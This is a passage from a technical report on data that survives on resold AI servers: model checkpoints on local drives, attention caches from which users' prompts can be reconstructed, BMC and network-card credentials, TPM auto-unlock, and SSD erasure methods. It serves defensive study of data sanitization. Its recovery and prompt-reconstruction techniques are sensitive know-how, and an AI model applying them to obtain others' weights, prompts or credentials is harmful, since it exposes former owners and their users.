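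Colin Drewes and colleagues exploited this effect in *Pentimento* (2023), a study of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). These are chips with circuits that users can reconfigure, and Amazon rents them out through its cloud. The researchers loaded a timing circuit onto an FPGA after a previous design was gone. The circuit measured small differences in how fast signals travelled along the wires that design had used, and from these the researchers could infer the values the wires had held. They needed to know the earlier design's physical layout to do this.

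A similar attack on an AI accelerator is conceivable, since a server that answers users may hold the same weights in the same places for weeks. But the FPGA attack worked because the next user could build a sensor into the chip. The circuits of a GPU and its memory are fixed, and an ordinary read returns only the stored ones and zeros, with no measure of wear. Nobody appears to have published a way to read such traces from HBM. An attacker would also need to know where each weight had been stored, and memory controllers scatter neighboring data across chips in patterns that 3mdeb describes as usually not public. Any model that the server ran later would have added its own wear.

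The number of bits is an even greater obstacle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's files contain about 6.9 trillion bits, whereas the FPGA experiments recovered values from a small number of wires. Even if an attacker could read a million worn cells per second, reading them all would take 80 days. If each reading were 95 percent accurate, about 19 percent of the four-bit weights would still be wrong. A cryptographic key is a far more realistic target. It may be only 256 bits long and stay in one place for years, and an attacker who gets a few bits wrong can try corrections until the key works.

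## Local drives that hold checkpoints, model copies and datasets

A server's solid-state drives keep their contents when the power goes off, so they are the most likely place for a second-hand buyer to find a model. Blankenship, in *The AI Hardware Refresh Wave*, writes that AI training hardware frequently holds weights, datasets and checkpoints on attached storage. He gives no evidence, and his employer, the ITAD firm HOBI, earns money by erasing such hardware. Technical papers and providers' documentation describe some systems that write a complete model to one server's drives and others that send everything over the network and leave almost nothing on the drives.

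### Local drives and shared storage

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current eight-GPU server, has the same number and size of drives as the B200, including eight data drives that hold 30.7 TB in total. NVIDIA lists its boot drives as "software encryptable", so the operating system would have to encrypt them. In newer rack-scale machines, each server is a thin tray. Lenovo fits up to eight 3.84 TB data drives and one boot drive in each four-GPU tray of its version of NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack. A full rack has 18 trays, so it could hold 144 data drives with a total capacity of about 550 TB.

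The shared storage that holds long-term data is a separate system, with its own machines and drives, that all the GPU servers reach over the network. An owner may keep it through several generations of GPU servers or replace it before them, so erasing one system doesn't mean the other has been erased. An owner who thinks of the GPU servers' own drives as scratch space may forget to erase them.

### Checkpoints on their way to shared storage

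A checkpoint moves from the accelerators' memory through host memory and local storage to a shared file system, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025). On a large run this produces hundreds to thousands of files, each with part of the model or the optimizer's state. Training stops or slows while the GPUs wait for a save, so engineers prefer to write to fast storage first and finish the upload in the background. NVIDIA suggests using the local drives in its GB200 systems for temporary checkpoints or small, very frequent ones.

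NVIDIA also publishes software for this, described in its *Local Checkpointing*. Each server saves its own parts of the checkpoint to an SSD or to a RAM disk, a region of memory that behaves like a drive. The software deletes outdated checkpoints automatically. NVIDIA's *Usage guide* specifies space for at least two parts per training process, because the old part must be kept until the new one is complete. The newest checkpoint, the one a thief would most want, therefore stays on the drive unless someone deletes it when the job ends.

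The clearest published example of a complete checkpoint on one server comes from Snowflake, a data company. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to fix software, using one eight-GPU server for training and three more to generate practice attempts. They wrote the full 923 GB checkpoint to the training server's own NVMe drives in about 70 seconds, accepting that they would lose it if that server had to be replaced. The checkpoint contained everything needed to resume training except a large, unchanging table, which a buyer could take from the original model. Someone who bought that server with its drives unerased would not have needed shards from any other server.

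Other systems avoid local drives. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) follows a training run on 504 GPUs in which each server copied its shard into a reserved region of host memory and then sent it to shared storage. The servers wrote an average of 20.55 GB each, or 1,295 GB in total, and the storage system received the same amount. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps frequent small updates in the memory of the server and one of its neighbors, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) collects shards in host memory before writing them to permanent storage. In all three designs, the copies on the server disappear soon after it loses power.

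Operators also have a practical reason to avoid local drives, because an interrupted job may resume on a different server. NVIDIA therefore tells users of its Run:ai scheduling software always to save checkpoints to shared network storage. Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* instead describes very large jobs that can recover from a checkpoint on the local node and have backups elsewhere. In such documents, "local" can mean memory as well as disk. Commercial AI labs do not generally publish which method they use, so it is hard to say how many retired training servers have checkpoint shards on their drives.

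### Copies of models and datasets

Servers that answer users have a stronger reason to store a whole model. A service must reload its weights whenever it starts, adds capacity or replaces a failed machine, and users may be waiting. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the loading time by preparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro once, offline, in exactly the layout the GPUs need. The prepared weights take up about 217 GB for each of a server's four GPUs, or 868 GB in total. A small accompanying file records the name, position and shape of every block of weights. Without it, a buyer might struggle to interpret the rearranged data.

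To save time when several servers start at once, Zhu and colleagues have each server read a different slice of the model from its own NVMe drives and get the rest from the other servers. If an operator stored only that slice on each server, resale would also be safer, because no single machine would have a complete copy on disk.

Dataset caches can fill in a similar way. CoreWeave, a GPU rental firm, runs a cache on every server in its customers' managed clusters. CoreWeave's *Local Object Transport Accelerator (LOTA)* explains that when a program reads a file from the company's object storage through this cache, the fetched data is also saved on the local disks of one or more servers. Each server contributes 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) by default, and when space runs out, the cache deletes the least recently used data first. If a customer uploaded a 100 MB file as twenty 5 MB parts and a program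 reads from one of them, the cache stores only that part. A single server may therefore hold pieces of many files. Model files read this way would be cached too.

CoreWeave encrypts the cached data on disk, although anyone with administrator access to the running server can read it.

Some operators clear local drives after every job. The University of Chicago's *Node-local Storage (local GRES)* page warns users of one of its clusters that the system wipes anything left on a server's local drive as soon as the job releases the drive. This limits how much data accumulates, though deleting files removes data less thoroughly than erasing the drive.

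### Conversations in attention caches

When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a key vector and a value vector for every token (a word or part of a word). The model uses these vectors whenever it produces more text. Keeping them in an attention cache, also called a KV cache, avoids recomputing them when the next request begins with the same text, as in a long conversation. *SARP* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which 95.7 percent of input tokens matched text already in the cache. With that much reuse, it is worth keeping caches for longer than GPU memory allows, so serving systems move them to host memory, local SSDs or shared storage.

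Providers' documentation suggests that this happens on a large scale. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, normally clears in-memory caches after five to ten minutes without use. Its extended option keeps them for up to 24 hours by moving them to "GPU-local storage". Glenn Lockwood, in his public notes on AI infrastructure, takes the equivalent OpenAI option to mean NVMe drives in the same server, which is plausible, though the phrase is ambiguous. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Persistent 0% prompt cache hits on GPT-5.5* quotes documentation saying that memory-only caching is unavailable for GPT-5.5 and all later models. If Lockwood is right, caches of users' prompts for the newer models routinely reach local drives. DeepSeek says it caches on hard disks and usually clears the cache within a few hours to a few days after the last use.

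Most of what remains on such a drive should be recent. StorageReview, a trade publication, tested attention caching on flash drives and estimated that in a RAID 0 array the software would write 1.6 times each drive's capacity every day. At that rate, new data replaces old in about 15 hours. The conversations at risk are therefore those from the server's last day of use, because nothing replaces them once it stops taking requests.

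OpenAI points out that its cache stores key and value vectors and not the tokens themselves, but prompts can still be reconstructed from such vectors. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shadow in the Cache*. In their most effective attack, the attacker runs a copy of the model, tries candidate tokens, and compares the vectors each one produces with those in the stolen cache. The right token matches much more closely than the others, and the attacker then moves to the next position. The attack needs the cache from only a single layer.

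The tests of this attack used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 real conversations. When the attacker had the exact weights and some advance knowledge of how the model behaves, the reconstructed text scored at least 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to the original on all five models tested that way. When the attacker had only the weights of the public model from which a fine-tuned model was made, the text scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning using the first layer's cache but 0.26 using a middle layer's. The attack failed when the attacker had the weights of a different model. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on models as large as those in commercial services, or on a cache taken from a second-hand drive.

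Keeping a model's weights private may not stop a buyer from reading its users' cached prompts, because the server that cached the prompts also ran the model and may have the weights on the same drives. If the model is open, the buyer can download the weights. Luo and colleagues add that services almost always store these caches unencrypted, because encrypting them in software would slow down the answers. They propose a faster way of scrambling the cached vectors, which mostly adds less than one percent to response times. A self-encrypting drive with locking turned on also avoids the delay.

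### Logs, crash dumps and swap

Logs can expose conversations as plain text, which a reader can understand without a model. Guo and Tomlinson advise AI data centers to record users' queries and the model's answers in order to detect misuse. These records usually go to a central system, but a server may keep a local copy, for instance while it waits to upload them. Ordinary error logs may also include file paths, customer names or access tokens that a program printed by mistake.

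A crash dump is a copy of memory written to disk when a program or the operating system fails, for use in diagnosing the failure. Swap is disk space that the operating system uses when memory runs short. Both can put prompts, keys and pieces of a model from volatile memory onto a drive, where they remain after the power is off. An ordinary dump includes host memory but not the accelerators' HBM. A full dump of a B300's 2 TB of host memory would not fit uncompressed on a 1.92 TB boot drive, but a dump of one program might.

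Swap is probably the smaller concern on AI servers. It is far too slow for most AI work, and Kubernetes, which many operators use to assign jobs to servers, by default will not start on a machine with swap turned on. No study seems to have measured how often second-hand AI servers contain swap or dumps.

NVIDIA's experimental tool Dynamo Snapshot saves the state of a GPU application after it has loaded and restores it later, cutting start-up from about a minute to about ten seconds. The snapshot could contain any password or key that the application had in memory at that moment. An owner who searches only for model files and datasets would miss the snapshot.

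### A model with one trillion parameters

The size of a checkpoint depends on how many bytes the software saves for each parameter. Han and colleagues count 14 bytes for a common training method with the optimizer Adam. Two bytes hold the weight that the GPUs compute with, four hold a more precise copy of it, and eight hold two running averages that Adam uses to decide the next adjustment. Yao and He's checkpoint held roughly eight bytes per parameter because they mostly used a different optimizer, Muon, which needs only one such average, and did not save the two-byte copy in the same checkpoint.

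The table applies these figures to a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, trained on 256 servers that each save an equal share.

| What the software saves | Bytes per parameter | Total | Share on each of 256 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB | 7.8 GB |
| Checkpoint with Adam | 14 | 14 TB | 55 GB |
| Checkpoint with Muon | 8 | 8 TB | 31 GB |
| 8-bit copy for serving | 1 | 1 TB | Not divided |

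A thief who only wants to run the model needs 2 TB of the 14 TB checkpoint.

The full 14 TB checkpoint would fit on the data drives of a single B300 server, but it is spread over 256 servers because each one saves the part it was working on. Each server's 55 GB shard takes up about 0.2 percent of its local space. Keeping two versions of that shard and two of another server's would take 219 GB, or 0.7 percent, so lack of space won't force anyone to delete old shards.

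The serving copy takes up 1 TB, which fits on one large drive, but the server may spread it over all eight drives in the usual RAID 0 array.

### What a buyer would have to collect

Suppose that a buyer needs k shards, each on a different server, and that each server escapes erasure with probability p. If the escapes are independent, the chance that a full set survives is

P(full set) = p^k

| Chance that one server escapes erasure | 1 server needed | 8 servers needed | 256 servers needed |
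|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵¹² |
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% | 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| 90% | 90% | 43% | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 99% | 99% | 92% | 8% |

With 256 shards, at least one would probably be missing even if the owner erased only 1 in every 100 servers. The surviving shards must also reach the same buyer, and they should come from the same point in training.

The right value of k can be much smaller than the number of servers in the cluster, because training often keeps several copies of the weights. For the 220-billion-parameter run described earlier, k would be 8, not 256.

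The formula also assumes that each server escapes or fails to escape on its own, which is not how erasure usually goes wrong. Staff process equipment in batches. A rack may miss its turn because someone entered the wrong location in an inventory, or a faulty script may report success on every machine it touched. If eight shards sit in one rack and the whole rack misses erasure one time in a hundred, the chance of a full set is 1 percent, not 10⁻¹⁶. More generally, if a mistake exposes all the servers together with probability q, and otherwise they escape independently, then

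P(full set) = q + (1 − q) × p^k

For large k the second term is practically zero, so nearly all the risk comes from the shared mistake.

One unwiped rack would not be enough to recover the 256-server checkpoint. A B300 server takes up ten of the 42 units in a standard rack, so each rack holds four servers and the checkpoint would span 64 racks. The whole cluster would have to be left unwiped. This could happen if, say, a lender repossessed a bankrupt company's machines and sold them as they stood, and the same buyer might also get them all.

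Replicas help the buyer too. Engineers make them so that a job can survive the loss of a server. NVIDIA's local checkpointing software can group servers so that every member of a group stores the shards of all the others. With groups of two, a buyer needs only one server from each pair, and the chance becomes

P(full set) = [1 − (1 − p)²]^(k/2)

If p is 10 percent and there are eight shards, this gives a chance of about one in 770, compared with one in 100 million without replicas. The gain depends on where the copies are. Han and colleagues put each replica in the same rack as the original, because whole racks rarely fail. Their replicas stay in memory. If a system with the same layout stored them on SSDs, a buyer who got a complete missed rack would gain little from the replicas, because the rack would also hold the originals.

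Serving copies turn the calculation around. If n servers each have the entire model, the buyer needs just one of them, and the chance that at least one survives is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 servers independently has a 1 percent chance (p) of escaping erasure, the chance that at least one escapes is 63 percent. If mistakes instead affect all 100 servers together, the chance falls to 1 percent, but 100 copies would then reach the market at once. An AI company may run a popular model on thousands of servers, which is another reason to worry more about its serving fleet than its training cluster.

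### What fragments are worth

No one seems to have measured what an incomplete set of weights would be worth to a thief, but it depends largely on how the engineers divided the model. Losing one shard damages the whole model if each shard holds a slice of every layer, but leaves the other layers intact if each holds a block of consecutive layers. Han and colleagues list a recovery system called CheckFree, which replaces a block lost during training with an average of its neighbors, with some loss of accuracy. A skilled thief with plenty of computing power might repair a stolen model in a similar way and then train it further. In a mixture-of-experts model, losing a few experts might only make the model worse at some tasks.

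This kind of repair can't work when most of the model is missing. A competitor might learn the number and size of the layers, but that is worth much less than the model.

A fragment of a model could still help someone read users' prompts. The vectors in the first layer's attention cache depend only on the input tokens and the model's earliest weights. In principle, a buyer with the shard that contains those weights could try to reconstruct prompts from a first-layer cache without the rest of the model. This follows from the method of Luo and colleagues, who tested it with complete models.

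A fragment of a model is usually worth little, but a small add-on can be an exception. Companies often adapt a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, a typical add-on has two matrices of 8,192 by 16, which together have 0.4 percent as many numbers. The file may be under a gigabyte. A thief who recovers it has the company's entire adapted model if the original is free to download, but the add-on is almost useless if the original is closed and the thief doesn't have a copy.

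Datasets remain the most useful when only fragments survive, because each record makes sense without the others. One 5 MB part from a cache like CoreWeave's could hold around 800,000 words of plain English. If those words were medical notes, that part could expose thousands of patients even if the buyer never found the other nineteen. Text already converted to tokens is only slightly harder to read, because the table for converting it back is public for many models and often sits in the same folder as the weights.

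## Firmware chips, management controllers and network cards

A server with every drive removed still has dozens of chips that keep data without power. Most are far too small to hold a large model, but they can hold passwords, certificates, network addresses and the drives' encryption keys. Some network cards can store much more because they are small computers with their own solid-state drives.

### How much the chips hold and how to clear them

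Some statements of volatility, such as Dell's 2024 statement for the PowerEdge R6625, also include instructions for clearing each chip. The R6625 has the same kinds of management and security chips as a GPU server, although it is not one. The table combines Dell's statement with NVIDIA's specifications for an accelerator card and a network card, and compares each part's capacity with the 865 GB of files in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

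| Part | Capacity | Share of the 865 GB | What it can hold | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC flash | 8 GB + 4 MB | 0.9% | Management software, user data, logs | Built-in tool, which clears only part of it |
| Main firmware chips | 32 MB + 4 MB | 0.004% | Start-up code and settings | No utility can clear them |
| Battery-backed settings memory | 256 bytes | Practically none | Clock, start-up settings | Setup menu, jumper or battery removal |
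| TPM | 128 bytes | Practically none | Encryption keys | Setup menu |
| Disk controller's backup flash | 64 GB | 7% | Cached disk data | User cannot clear it |
| H100 card's firmware chip | 1 MB | 0.0001% | Start-up code | No public instructions found |
| BlueField-3 network card | 168 GB | 19% | Its own operating system, logs, software | Separate wipes for its two main stores |

Dell's figure of 128 bytes for the TPM looks too low, since these chips normally come with a certificate larger than that. But even 128 bytes is enough for four 256-bit keys.

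Server makers differ on which chips they list as containing user data. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* for one of its servers lists no user data on the main firmware chip or on either baseboard management controller (BMC) chip. Nutanix's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* (2023), which covers servers that Supermicro built for it, lists user data on the main firmware chip and tells owners to erase it with a programmer, a device that rewrites a chip directly. The servers differ, but the companies may also define "user data" differently. A statement that a BMC chip holds no user data is therefore weak evidence that it contains no passwords.

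NVIDIA does not seem to have published a statement of volatility, a document describing which memory keeps data without power, for its data center accelerators. It has published one for the Jetson Thor, a small computer module. The module's working memory clears at power-off, but the flash chip that holds its start-up code must be erased separately. The same is probably true of an accelerator board. The board's 1 MB firmware chip could hold a password, but ordinary programs have no reason to write one there.

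NVIDIA nevertheless sold a service, *Media Retention Services* (2020), that let DGX A100 owners keep certain failed components instead of returning them for replacement, in case sensitive data remained in their memory. The service shows that some customers wanted this precaution, but it isn't evidence that anyone had recovered data from an accelerator. Parts can also leave an owner's control through repairs, as well as through sales.

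### Passwords and settings on the main board

The BMC is the most likely of the small parts to contain a useful password. NVIDIA's firmware notes for the DGX H100 mention files of users and passwords, certificate chains, and settings for connecting the BMC to a company's directory of staff accounts. The BMC in Dell's server also stores event logs and its own network address.

Dell warns that the user cannot clear the BMC's memory completely, because it also contains the software that runs the controller. Dell's Retire System function removes the user data, logs and saved firmware files, but the owner has to run it separately from erasing the drives, while the server still works. Dell also stores a copy of the event log in a 4 MB chip on the power-button panel, which the user cannot clear. That log is more likely to reveal the machine's history than to reveal a password.

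The UEFI, the start-up software on the main firmware chips, also stores settings, which can include the address of a server that the machine starts from over the network or certificates that the owner added. Restoring the defaults should replace these values, even though no utility clears the whole chip. In the XE8545, Dell assigns 16 bytes of the battery-backed memory to the password that protects the settings. A buyer who recovered this password would gain little unless the previous owner also used it on other machines.

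Reinstalling the operating system doesn't solve any of this. Guo and Tomlinson note that firmware survives both reinstallation and disk replacement. They are concerned with malicious code, but a previous owner's settings can persist for the same reason.

Some servers also have removable storage inside the case. The R6625 can take two SD cards of up to 64 GB each, and the XE8545 has an internal USB key. The operating system can write ordinary files to both, so the owner should remove them along with the drives.

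### Cards with storage of their own

The backup flash on a disk controller can hold more data than the BMC, but data should reach it only when the power fails. In the R6625's controllers, 64 GB of flash backs up an 8 GB cache, so one power cut could leave at most 8 GB there, which is less than 1 percent of the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro but enough for many documents. No one appears to have tested whether earlier backups remain in the rest of the flash. Express Computer Systems' *Dell PowerEdge XE9680 Rack Server Chassis (16x E3.S EDSFF)*, a reseller's listing, offers one of these controllers, the H965i, for an eight-GPU server. The user cannot clear the flash, so an owner worried about it would have to keep or destroy the card.

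BlueField cards are the only parts in the table that could hold a substantial share of a large model. NVIDIA calls them data processing units because they take over networking, storage and security work from the server's main processors. Each BlueField-3 runs its own copy of the Ubuntu operating system and has a 128 GB solid-state drive for the system, logs and applications. It also has 40 GB of eMMC, another kind of flash, for start-up code, and 512 MB for the settings of its own BMC.

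The two network cards in a DGX B200 have 336 GB in total, 39 percent of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs. One card could hold a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. NVIDIA also puts the same drive and eMMC on a BlueField-3 model that carries traffic between GPU servers. A server with eight of those, one for each accelerator, would have 1,344 GB on its network cards, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs.

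The card's drive is large enough to hold a model, but a model would not normally end up there because data can travel between the network and the accelerators' memory without passing through the drive. NVIDIA lists "burst buffer" support for background checkpointing among the card's features, meaning that the card can help with a fast temporary store for checkpoints. An operator might conceivably set up that store on the card itself, but there seems to be no published example.

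A cloud provider's own secrets are a more realistic concern. The card can encrypt network connections and stored data, so it may hold the keys for both, as well as addresses and certificates for the provider's internal network. NVIDIA describes the newer BlueField-4 as a data center control system that keeps the provider's management separate from customers' work. A customer who wipes a rented server would therefore not normally be able to wipe its card, so the provider has to do it.

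NVIDIA's factory reset for a BlueField card has four steps. The owner resets the card's BMC, wipes the eMMC and the solid-state drive with separate commands, resets the UEFI, and then resets the network settings. NVIDIA says both wipes are irreversible. Someone who stops after the first step leaves the drive unwiped. A tool that erases the server's own drives may not reach the card's drive, because the card runs separately from the server's main operating system.

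Clearing data from network cards before resale will matter more as their storage grows. The BlueField-4 has up to 512 GB of solid-state storage, equal to 59 percent of the total size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's files. NVIDIA lists flash encryption among the card's security features, but encryption helps little if the buyer gets a working key with the card.

### When the TPM unlocks the drives

The same problem can arise with a complete server whose TPM releases the drive keys automatically at each restart. A common way to set this up works as follows:

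1. The TPM seals the disk key, which means encrypting it so that only the same TPM can recover it, and only under conditions the owner has chosen.
2. When the server starts, each piece of start-up software computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the next piece before running it. The TPM adds each hash to a register.
3. The TPM checks the registers against the values in the owner's conditions. If they match, and the user has entered any required PIN, it releases the key.
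4. The drives unlock and the operating system starts.

The hashes in step 2 are called boot measurements. The TPM adds one by hashing the register's old value together with the new measurement:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Software cannot directly set a register to a chosen value, and a change anywhere in the sequence changes the result. According to NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches, which also have TPMs, register 0 covers the firmware, register 4 the boot loader and the core of the operating system, and register 7 the certificates that determine which start-up software the machine accepts.

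A drive sold separately stays locked in another server, because that server has a different TPM. But if one buyer gets the drives and the original server with nothing changed, the measurements match and the drives unlock as usual. A login screen, if there is one, is then the only protection for the data.

For this to happen, the drives must still contain data and the TPM must still be able to recover the key. If the owner tied the key to register 4, it stays sealed when a buyer replaces the boot loader to get around the login. Tying it only to register 7 is weaker, because different software signed under the same certificates can produce the same value. A PIN prevents automatic release, and the TPM limits how many times a buyer can guess it. Operators with thousands of servers have a reason not to use one, since somebody would have to enter it whenever a machine restarted.

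NVIDIA recommends storing the keys for its drive-locking tool on the TPM instead of in the file system, so that they survive if the owner reinstalls the operating system. This is useful during maintenance but risky before a sale, because the owner might think a reinstalled server is clean while the TPM still has the keys to the old data. The keys' survival also suggests that they do not depend on the exact software that was running before.

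The owner can prevent this by clearing the TPM, which Dell offers as an option in the server's setup menu. If no other copy of the key exists, the data becomes unreadable, which is a form of cryptographic erase. A recovery key saved elsewhere would still unlock the data.

Removing the TPM is another option, but the repair instructions are unsuitable for a seller. NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement* for the DGX A100 tells technicians to disable drive encryption before removing the old module, and the document of the same name for the DGX H100 tells them to set it up again after installing the new one. These steps suit an owner who wants to keep using the data, but a seller who followed only the first would leave the drives unlocked.

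Some systems keep encryption keys outside the equipment. Lenovo's storage systems can fetch drive keys from either a built-in key manager or an external key server. With an external server, a buyer gets the encrypted drives but not the keys, as long as the owner cuts off the system's access to the server before the sale.

### Leaked credentials and revocation

A leaked login is useful only while some system still accepts it. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers with the same BMC password and sells 500 of them. If a buyer recovers the password, it will work on each of the other 9,500 until the company changes it there. If every BMC had its own password, the leaked one would work only on the server the buyer already owns. Studies of resold routers have found credentials for their former owners' networks, so the risk is real.

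The buyer must also be able to reach a system that accepts the credential. NVIDIA recommends putting BMCs on a separate management network behind a firewall and allowing remote access only through a secure route such as a VPN. A buyer with a BMC password would then have to get into that network first. A login for the company's central directory could be more dangerous, because other systems may accept it too.

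Revocation means making a credential stop working before it expires. The owner revokes a password by changing it on every system that accepts it, and an access token or login key by deleting it from the list of accepted ones. Certificates are harder to revoke because a system can verify one without contacting its issuer. The issuer can declare a certificate revoked, but this works only on systems that check for revocations. If a certificate has 90 days left when the server is sold, a system that never checks will accept it for those 90 days.

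The owner should revoke credentials before the server leaves the building. A thief who logs in even once with a stolen token may be able to create a new account, which will still work after the owner revokes the token.

Disk keys are an exception, because revocation depends on a system that can reject the credential. Anyone who has both an encrypted drive and its key can decrypt the data years later, whatever the former owner changes. The owner therefore has to destroy either the key or the data before the sale.

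### The accelerator's own identity key

Recent NVIDIA data center GPUs also contain a private key that the seller does not need to remove. NVIDIA gives each chip its own key during manufacture and fixes it in fuses, tiny elements that can be set only once. In a process called attestation, the GPU uses the key to sign a report on its own state, so that a customer can check that the chip is genuine and running approved firmware. NVIDIA publishes the certificates needed for this check through a public web service. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes the results, which include whether certificates used in the check have expired or been revoked.

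This key identifies the device, like a serial number. It contains no information about the models that earlier owners ran and does not unlock their drives. The next owner needs it for attestation.

A company that sells a GPU may still need to revoke the GPU's access to its systems. For example, its key server might release a model's decryption key to any GPU on an approved list. The sold GPU is still genuine and can still pass attestation, so the company has to remove it from the list. The company cannot rely on NVIDIA to revoke the chip's certificate, because nothing is wrong with the chip.

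Used accelerators of the same model can have different security hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, some A100 cards have an extra security chip outside the GPU, while others lack it because of a supply shortage. NVIDIA also permanently disables faulty memory channels in some H100-generation GPUs by programming fuses, which changes the measurements that attestation checks. As a result, a buyer using an older driver may see attestation fail on a chip that nobody has tampered with.

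## How drives are erased and how erasure fails

Deleting a file from a solid-state drive can leave most of its data on the flash chips. The operating system usually changes only the records that point to the file, according to *Standard for Sanitizing Storage* (2022), an advisory from the storage industry association SNIA. Modern drives have built-in commands that erase everything, but these work only if the drive responds, its firmware is correct and someone remembers to run them.

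### Why deleted data stays on the drive

Flash chips store data in pages and group the pages into blocks. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, a 2011 study by Wei, Grupp and colleagues, examined chips whose blocks typically had 64 to 256 pages. A drive can write one page at a time but can erase only a whole block, and it must erase a page before reusing it.

When a program changes a file, a solid-state drive writes the new version to an empty page and updates an internal map so that the old address leads to the new page. The old version stays until the drive erases the block that holds it, which may not happen until the drive needs more empty blocks. The operating system can tell the drive which addresses it no longer uses, but Wei and colleagues warn that this has no reliable effect on security.

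Wei and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to a drive, then took it apart and read the chips directly. They found up to 16 outdated copies of some files. Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost $200, so both criminals and states could afford one.

Drives also have more flash than their advertised capacity, which gives them room for this shuffling and for replacing worn-out blocks. Old data can end up in the extra flash, where ordinary read and write commands can't reach it. The drives in the 2011 study had 6 to 25 percent extra. If the same range applied to a DGX B200's 3.84 TB data drives, each would have 230 to 960 GB of extra flash.

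Erasing selected files is particularly unreliable. Wei and colleagues tested 13 methods of overwriting single files, including several from government standards, and every one left data behind. Even after deleting files and filling the free space 100 times, they could recover up to 87 percent of the deleted data. An owner who deletes the models but leaves the operating system in place for the buyer could therefore leave the models recoverable.

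### Clear, purge and destroy

The usual reference for erasing drives is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, also known as SP 800-88. NIST published Revision 2, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in September 2025 to replace the 2014 version. It divides sanitization, which means making data infeasible to recover for a given level of effort, into three methods. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard define them as follows:

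- **Clear** protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal connection. It covers every address the user can reach, but not necessarily the spare flash.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, and leaves the drive potentially reusable.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection as purge but leaves the drive unable to store data.

Clear is too weak for an SSD that held a model or customer data, because a buyer with a chip reader might recover data it missed. Phonecheck, a company that tests used devices, reports that the final text recommends purge over clear whenever possible.

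The 2014 version gave instructions for particular kinds of equipment. NIST has removed nearly all of them and now refers readers to IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard their organization has approved. But it has expanded its advice on cryptographic erase. The revision is mostly about running a sanitization program, with policies, records and people responsible for them. It also covers how far an owner should trust a drive maker's erase commands.

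Two of the changes listed in the draft affect daily work. Chandramouli and Hibbard drop the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, which they say adds very little protection. They also no longer expect owners to read back the contents of erased drives, or even a sample, unless the owners' organization requires it. Normally, the person erasing a drive checks that the command finished without errors and that the drive is healthy.

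IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from an engineering association, defines clearing, purging and destroying for each kind of storage. It applies to every place on a drive that could hold user data, including spare flash and blocks the drive no longer uses. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, explains that its drafters wanted binding requirements because a claim of compliance means nothing if the standard contains only suggestions. A seller's assurance that they "followed NIST" is therefore of little use unless the record also names the method and the standard used.

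### What each erasure method does

Several of these methods have similar names but give very different protection.

| Method | What it does | What it needs | Level | Can the drive be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overwriting | Replaces the data at every address the server can reach | A working drive and time | Clear | Yes |
| NVMe format | Resets the drive's layout, with optional erasure | The right option | Usually clear | Yes |
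| NVMe sanitize: block erase | Erases the flash blocks, including spare ones | A working drive with correct firmware | Purge | Yes |
| NVMe sanitize: cryptographic erase | Destroys the key to encrypted data | Encryption from the start and no other key copies | Purge | Yes |
| Shredding | Cuts the drive into pieces | Pieces small enough to break every chip | Not accepted by IEEE 2883 | No |
| Melting or burning | Destroys the chips | A specialist facility | Destroy | No |

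Ordinary overwriting of a DGX B200's eight data drives would take about 40 minutes if they were written as fast as Snowflake's training server saved its 923 GB checkpoint. In the 2011 study, two passes were enough to erase most drives, but one drive still had about 1 GB of its original data after twenty passes.

The NVMe format command is easy to misuse because the person running it chooses whether it also erases the data, replaces the encryption key or does neither, and it may apply to only one section of a drive. SNIA classifies formatting as "clear", so a log entry of "formatted" is poor evidence that a drive is safe to sell.

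The sanitize command is stricter. It covers the whole device, including caches, and blocks all reads and writes until it succeeds (Suhler, 2023, *Storage Sanitization*). The drive can use block erase, cryptographic erase or overwriting. Overwriting suits hard disks better than SSDs because each write wears flash slightly.

Degaussing, which erases hard disks with a strong magnetic field, does not work on SSDs. Wei and colleagues put seven flash chips through a degausser that could thoroughly erase modern hard disks, and all the data survived.

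### How cryptographic erase works

Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted data on the drive and destroys the key. This takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive is. On a self-encrypting drive, it works as follows:

1. A random number generator in the drive produces a data key, which the standards call the media encryption key. It is often 256 bits long.
2. The drive encrypts everything it writes with this key and decrypts it when the server reads it back.
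3. The drive has to remember the data key when the power is off, so it stores the key in encrypted form. Encrypting one key with another is called wrapping. If the owner has turned on locking, the wrapping key should depend on the owner's password.
4. To erase the drive, the firmware destroys the data key, or the key that wraps it, and generates a new data key for the next user.

A buyer who reads the chips directly might find two things:

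stored data = encrypt(data key, original data)

wrapped key = encrypt(wrapping key, data key)

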